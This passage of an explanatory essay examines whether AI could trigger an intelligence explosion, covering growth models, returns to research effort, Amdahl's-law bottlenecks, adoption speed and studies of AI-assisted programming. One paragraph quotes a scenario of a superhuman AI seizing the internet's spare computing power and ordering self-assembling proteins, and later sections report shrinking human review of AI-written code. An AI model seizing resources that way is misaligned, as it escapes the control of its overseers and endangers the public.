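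The thesis is hard to test because steps that are equal on one scale of intelligence can be unequal on another. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual ratings, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. But the choice between these two scales doesn't affect whether growth is unlimited, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

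### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the problem as one of investment. An AI system can use its thinking to get more computing power or improve its own algorithms, and the question is how much extra thinking this makes possible.

He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised it to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

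The reaction's speed also depended on how soon the neutrons emerged. About 0.6 per cent of them emerged after a delay, and the reaction needed these to keep growing. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. But with *k* at 0.99, shorter delays would only have made the reaction die out sooner. A constant speedup is like shortening the delays, whereas an intelligence explosion needs a higher *k*.

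Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Easy discoveries run out, and each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. Millions of machines as clever as von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over more of the work in a world economy that already grows by reinvesting. Growth speeds up, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to a year, but no single system races ahead. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
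- **Explosion (*k* far above 1).** An AI system quickly improves its own software or obtains far more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion partly by appealing to human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection. He admits that this argument is very oversimplified. The evidence is also indirect, because natural selection improved those brains rather than the brains redesigning themselves.

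His other argument is better. People invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, while an AI system could use its gains to make itself larger or faster. This is a good reason to expect a higher *k* for AI than for people, but it doesn't show that *k* would be above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a similar idea mathematically. In its model, runaway improvement begins when feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of research, not at a particular level of intelligence.

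### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that research gets harder. It compares the rate of progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it, measured mainly by the effective number of researchers, which is spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

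These findings seem to rule out an explosion, but they describe research by people, whose numbers don't rise automatically when chips improve. Economists often use this version of the growth equation, where *L* is the number of researchers and *a* is a constant:

d*I*/d*t* = *aL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*I*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

*λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, *p* is 1 − *β*, so growth is slower than exponential whenever ideas get harder to find.

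Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *I*. That raises *p* to 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 if *λ* is larger than *β*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the *returns to research effort*, *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

When growth is steady, *r* is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. For chips, an 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, and density doubled about 20 times over the same period, so *r* was about 5. For the US economy, effort doubled every 13 years, while income per person doubles about every 35 years at 2 per cent growth, so *r* was about 0.4. Research got much harder in both cases, but *r* was above 1 only for chips. The chip figure is too high to apply to a software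 explosion, because Bloom and his colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as researchers.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have tried to measure *r* for software, which has the fastest feedback loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in a 2025 report for Forethought that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews an earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues and finds that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

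*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson and Eth co-wrote, relies mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill studied three areas of AI research and measured effort by the number of people who had published papers. Their central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes returns below 1.

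Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, and therefore a *p* of 1.39. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. With full automation, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and the equation would reach infinity about two months later. Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited.

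A *λ* of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. Ord's version of the model limits *λ* to 1. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, progress would still accelerate, but would take about 23 months to become ten times faster.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of *r* could be wrong. The number of chips grew rapidly during the period studied, and some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low. Economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold at much higher rates.

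A shortage of computing power could matter even more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the result depends on whether more researchers can make up for limited computing power. If they easily can, the condition is the same as before. If they can't, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, and software improvements alone can cause an explosion only if *p* is above 1 with a fixed number of researchers, in which case people could have caused it without AI.

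Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and an AI system needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of expert research. The company could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ, although the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. Such a workforce would provide a huge but fixed speedup. If *r* were below 1, progress would speed up sharply and then slow down.

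### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

People still do much of the work in AI research, so partial automation is also worth measuring. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress would speed up today if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index of AI capability. The calculation assumes that *r* is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. For progress to accelerate, a 4.5-point gain must then at least double research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.

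Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to about 9 per cent per point. Crossing the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, and they think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

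The conclusion depends on the inputs. The estimates they list for the yearly improvement in algorithms include 2.5-fold at the largest scale and tenfold. If research effort still triples each year, the 2.5-fold estimate raises the threshold to about 18 per cent per point, while the tenfold estimate lowers it to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual effect. However, research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

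The effect could also have risen recently above its average of 9 per cent. If productivity rose only 50 per cent over the first 8 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last 8, the recent effect would be about 13 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

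There is some evidence that AI systems mainly make the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, because agents have so far mostly found low-hanging fruit. METR has studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

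Even strong feedback might be limited to tasks that computers can check easily. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. AI's ability to make its own training cheaper could improve faster and faster for years, while its ability to run a hospital improved much more slowly.

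## How much speedup survives experiments, institutions and other slow steps?

Faster thinking can speed up only part of a hospital's work, because wounds take time to heal, patients have to travel, and a surgeon can operate on only one person at a time. Most large projects mix thinking with slower work of this kind. A machine that learned ten million times faster than people would speed up only some steps, and the rest would then take up nearly all of a project's time.

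### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any project. If a share *f* of the work runs *k* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole project runs *S* times faster:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Suppose a report takes ten days, nine to write and one for a colleague to check. If a machine writes a thousand times faster, the writing takes 13 minutes and the whole job takes just over a day, which is about ten times faster. If the machine writes ten million times faster, the writing takes less than a tenth of a second, but the job still takes a day. The table gives the speedup of the whole project for different values of *f* and *k*.

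| Share of the work that speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 10 | 999 | 909,000 |

Even if every other step ran at Smart's speedup, the whole project would run a million times faster only if the slow steps accounted for less than a millionth of the original time. In a ten-year project, that is under five minutes.

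Dividing work among more machines has a similar limit. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) explains it using the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order. One processor needs 1,023 additions to add 1,024 numbers. With enough processors, a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. But when a computer simulates three stars orbiting one another, each position depends on the one before, so extra processors can't calculate the later positions early.

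Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. A weather service that needs its forecast by six in the morning will use a faster computer to make the forecast more detailed. Similarly, a year-long project could include ten million times as much thinking, which might make the result much better, but the project would still take a year.

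### A drug that takes ten years

Drug development illustrates the law. Ten years is fairly typical for a new drug, but the breakdown in this table is invented.

| Step | Thinking, computing and paperwork (months) | Laboratory work, patients and waiting (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the molecule | 24 | 12 |
| Animal safety tests | 3 | 9 |
| Small human trials | 9 | 21 |
| Large human trial | 6 | 24 |
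| Regulator's review | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 48 | 72 |

An AI system working ten million times faster than people would finish the 48 months of thinking, computing and paperwork in about 13 seconds. Developing the drug would then take six years instead of ten, a speedup of 1.7 times. If the system were only a hundred times faster than people, development would take about six years and two weeks.

Moderna's vaccine against Covid-19 is a more extreme case. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna and US government scientists settled on the vaccine's design about two days later. The US regulator authorised it that December, after trials including one of about 30,000 people. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months.

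### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, raised this problem in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He accepts that people will probably build machines smarter than themselves, perhaps long before 2045, but he rejects "thinkism", his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it works out how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories. After two days a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly thinks not much would happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

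Ageing is one of his main examples. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing research, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists who were a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers still have to check them against real systems, which run no faster than before.

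Kelly expects AI to speed up science and hopes the gain will be large, but he objects to the idea that the change will be instant. His objection therefore counts heavily against a ten-millionfold speedup of discovery but hardly at all against a tenfold one.

Protein folding has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years, so computation did replace many experiments. But AlphaFold depended on earlier slow experiments, because it was trained on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century.

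### Making the slow steps faster

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, argues that a superhuman intelligence would need less data than people do and could get it sooner.

It argues that people often overlook discoveries they already have everything they need to make. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. A cleverer mind might find similar missed opportunities in today's libraries. This is plausible, but the example was chosen with hindsight. Many other ideas seemed just as good, and only testing showed that they were wrong.

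The post also describes ways to get more from experiments, such as running them in parallel. It cites a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once. If cells take two days to respond, all the results are ready in two days, whereas testing the compounds one at a time would take more than eight years. However, the cells still take two days to respond, and a trial in which a thousand patients each take a drug for a year still takes a year.

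Smaller experiments can be quicker as well as cheaper. The post suggests replacing a weight dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a speck of diamond dropped inside a tiny vacuum chamber. A fall of one millimetre is about 56,000 times shorter than a fall from the tower but only about 240 times quicker, because the speck has little time to pick up speed. Many biological experiments can't be shrunk, since a drug for people eventually has to work in a whole person.

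Choosing better experiments may be the most promising of these methods. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster.

Simulation could replace some experiments, as it already has for most bridges. *Think Twice* predicts that superhuman AI would extend this to biology. Each time an experiment confirmed part of a model, the AI could run that part millions of times faster than real time. As with Szabo's objection to simulated evolution, this depends on whether the simulation is both accurate and fast. Simulations of living cells mostly don't meet that standard yet, though simulations of bridges do.

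These methods would shorten the hypothetical drug's development more than the ten-millionfold speedup did. Suppose parallel testing cuts the laboratory work from 12 months to 3, simulation cuts the animal tests from 9 to 4, and overlapping the small trials shortens them from 21 to 12. Suppose also that recruiting patients at more hospitals shortens the large trial from 24 months to 15, of which 12 are the treatment itself, and that a quicker regulator takes 1 month instead of 6. The drug would then take 35 months instead of ten years, a 3.4-fold speedup. Even if every other step became instantaneous, the year of treatment would limit the speedup to tenfold, unless the regulator accepted an earlier sign of success, such as a blood test.

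Companies developing Covid-19 vaccines overlapped the stages of their trials, and governments paid factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The previous record for vaccine development, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years. Money and urgency saved several years, although decades of earlier research also helped.

The post's example of rapid progress is the Second World War. Its author estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than in a similar period before the war, but admits that the figure is subjective. That is far below Smart's multiplier, but the wartime researchers were human. Nobody has tried having machines run their own laboratories on a large scale, so how far they could exceed the wartime speedup is unknown.

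### Fast computers in a slow world

Sandberg's 2018 paper estimates that computers could in theory switch about 100,000 times faster than they do now. Above about 10<sup>15</sup> changes of state a second, the energy involved would break the chemical bonds that hold a device together. Reaching that limit would extend electronics' lead over neurons from a factor of ten million to a trillion. But in a project where only 90 per cent of the work speeds up, the extra factor of 100,000 would make almost no difference, because the other 10 per cent would take as long as before.

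Communication has much less room to improve, since radio and optical signals already travel at or near the speed of light. Sensors are limited by how quickly light arrives, which a faster processor can't change. If a camera collects 10,000 photons for each pixel, the number varies randomly by about 1 per cent and the picture is clear. If the camera takes pictures a hundred times faster, each pixel gets only 100 photons, the random variation rises to 10 per cent and the picture looks grainy.

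Moving things is slower still. The computer that trained the Chalmers robot to flap spent nearly all its time waiting for the wings to move. Sandberg concludes that fast computing suits small systems with strong signals better than large systems with weak or uncertain signals. This counts against Smart's claim that what computers learn will quickly transform the economy, because much of the economy consists of large, heavy things.

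Extra speed can also stop being useful once a machine is fast enough. A car's airbag control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash to decide whether to inflate the airbag. Electronics could do this in the early 1970s, and faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. But crossing such a threshold can change a lot at once. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shock waves reach them, which would be impossible if the calculation took a minute longer.

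When fast and slow participants have to work together, the slowest one sets the pace. Sandberg points out that this gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with one another and to limit contact with people. Stock exchanges have already moved in this direction, as they began replacing trading floors with computers in the 1990s. Within two decades, delays had shrunk from seconds to milliseconds, too short for any human trader to react.

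This is good evidence for Smart's view, because people rebuilt an institution to run at machine speed. But share trading consists almost entirely of exchanging information, which makes it unusually easy to speed up. Trading this fast can also go wrong because nobody has time to check the information. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place 40 years earlier. Many exchanges now have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a sharp price movement, so people have deliberately added some slow steps.

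### Why organisations adopt technology slowly

An invention has little effect until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

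Electricity is one example. Factories began replacing steam engines with electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but at first many owners just put one big motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors. Computers followed a similar course. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that the large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff.

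Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Many American hospitals used a program meant to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When researchers tested it independently in one hospital system, it missed two thirds of cases. A program like this can be trained in days, but finding out whether it helps patients takes much longer.

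One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, because it runs on computers and phones that people already own. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code submissions labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent in little more than a year. The argument is therefore weaker for software than for hospitals. Still, people can use a tool without getting much more done, and programmers are the best-studied group for measuring that difference.

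### Do programmers work faster?

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up software developers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its help by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys that rely on such estimates.

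The experiment was small, involved people who already knew their code very well, and used tools that are now out of date. A larger one, reported in METR (2026), began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives a speedup of 6 per cent for the whole sample and between 5 and 25 per cent depending on the context.

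METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours without it.

An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it would shorten most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each and one that takes 20. AI shortens each of the nine by 5 per cent and the long one to 2 hours, which cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer leaves out the long task, the experiment measures a saving of only 5 per cent.

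Surveys include the people and tasks that the experiment missed, but they depend on guesswork. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made their work three times faster and multiplied the value of what they produced by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for extra jobs that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might spend an hour instead of a week building an elaborate interactive chart that doesn't improve the project much.

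Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample also wasn't random. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

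### Faster code, slower software

Company records avoid some of these problems because they show what people did. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year. He measured output by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that coworkers normally check before adding them to the main program. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. He and colleagues from outside the company used its records to study 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

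The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of this rise was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times the baseline. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the true effect could be higher or lower. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent from starting to use AI, though the researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with experience.

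They found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by about 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that existing systems are hard to change. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

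The extra code had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company responded mainly by automating review, the slow step. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

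A speedup can get past the limit in Amdahl's law when a slow step becomes part of the fast share, as happened here. Quality may have suffered little, since developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. But He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain, so some of the checking may only have been postponed.

Human review is also becoming rarer in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, though weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among "fleet operators", who run many AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

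A pull request is only a step towards a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and combined the site's public records with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. The study matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

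| What they counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The 180 per cent increase in commits therefore led to only a 30 per cent increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At that value, a large supply of code mostly can't make up for a shortage of people to review it, whereas it largely could if the elasticity were above 1.

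The model also gives the most that a stage can gain if AI supplies unlimited input from the stage before and human effort stays the same. If *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output would initially rise with 1 per cent more of that input, and *σ* is the elasticity, then:

maximum gain = (1 − *θ*)<sup>*σ*/(*σ* − 1)</sup>

With *σ* at 0.25, the exponent is −⅓, so a stage with a *θ* of 0.9 could produce at most 2.2 times as much, however quickly AI wrote code. In practice, developers would shift some of the time they saved to the later stages, which would raise the limit. The limit also applies only while people remain necessary, and AI could take over the later stages, as it did with code review at He and colleagues' company.

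Users may be the slowest step. Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but people haven't used new apps any more than before in their first three months. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people need longer to find them. The figures exclude software that companies build for their own use, where AI could be helping more.

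### A 52-fold speedup inside Anthropic

The largest speedup in AI research comes from a test that Anthropic runs on its own models. The model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without breaking the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

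This speedup applies to the code, and Anthropic's research as a whole has sped up much less. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research due to AI. Both are the company's own judgments, and the threshold is high enough that a moderate acceleration could fall below it.

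The two findings are compatible because the test has a fixed goal and an automatic score, while researchers also have to decide what to try and what the results mean. The starting code must also have been very inefficient, or no one could have made it 52 times faster. Code that engineers have already tuned has less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent. Even if Anthropic could make all its training code 52 times faster, a research project that spent 30 per cent of its time running that code would go only 1.4 times faster.
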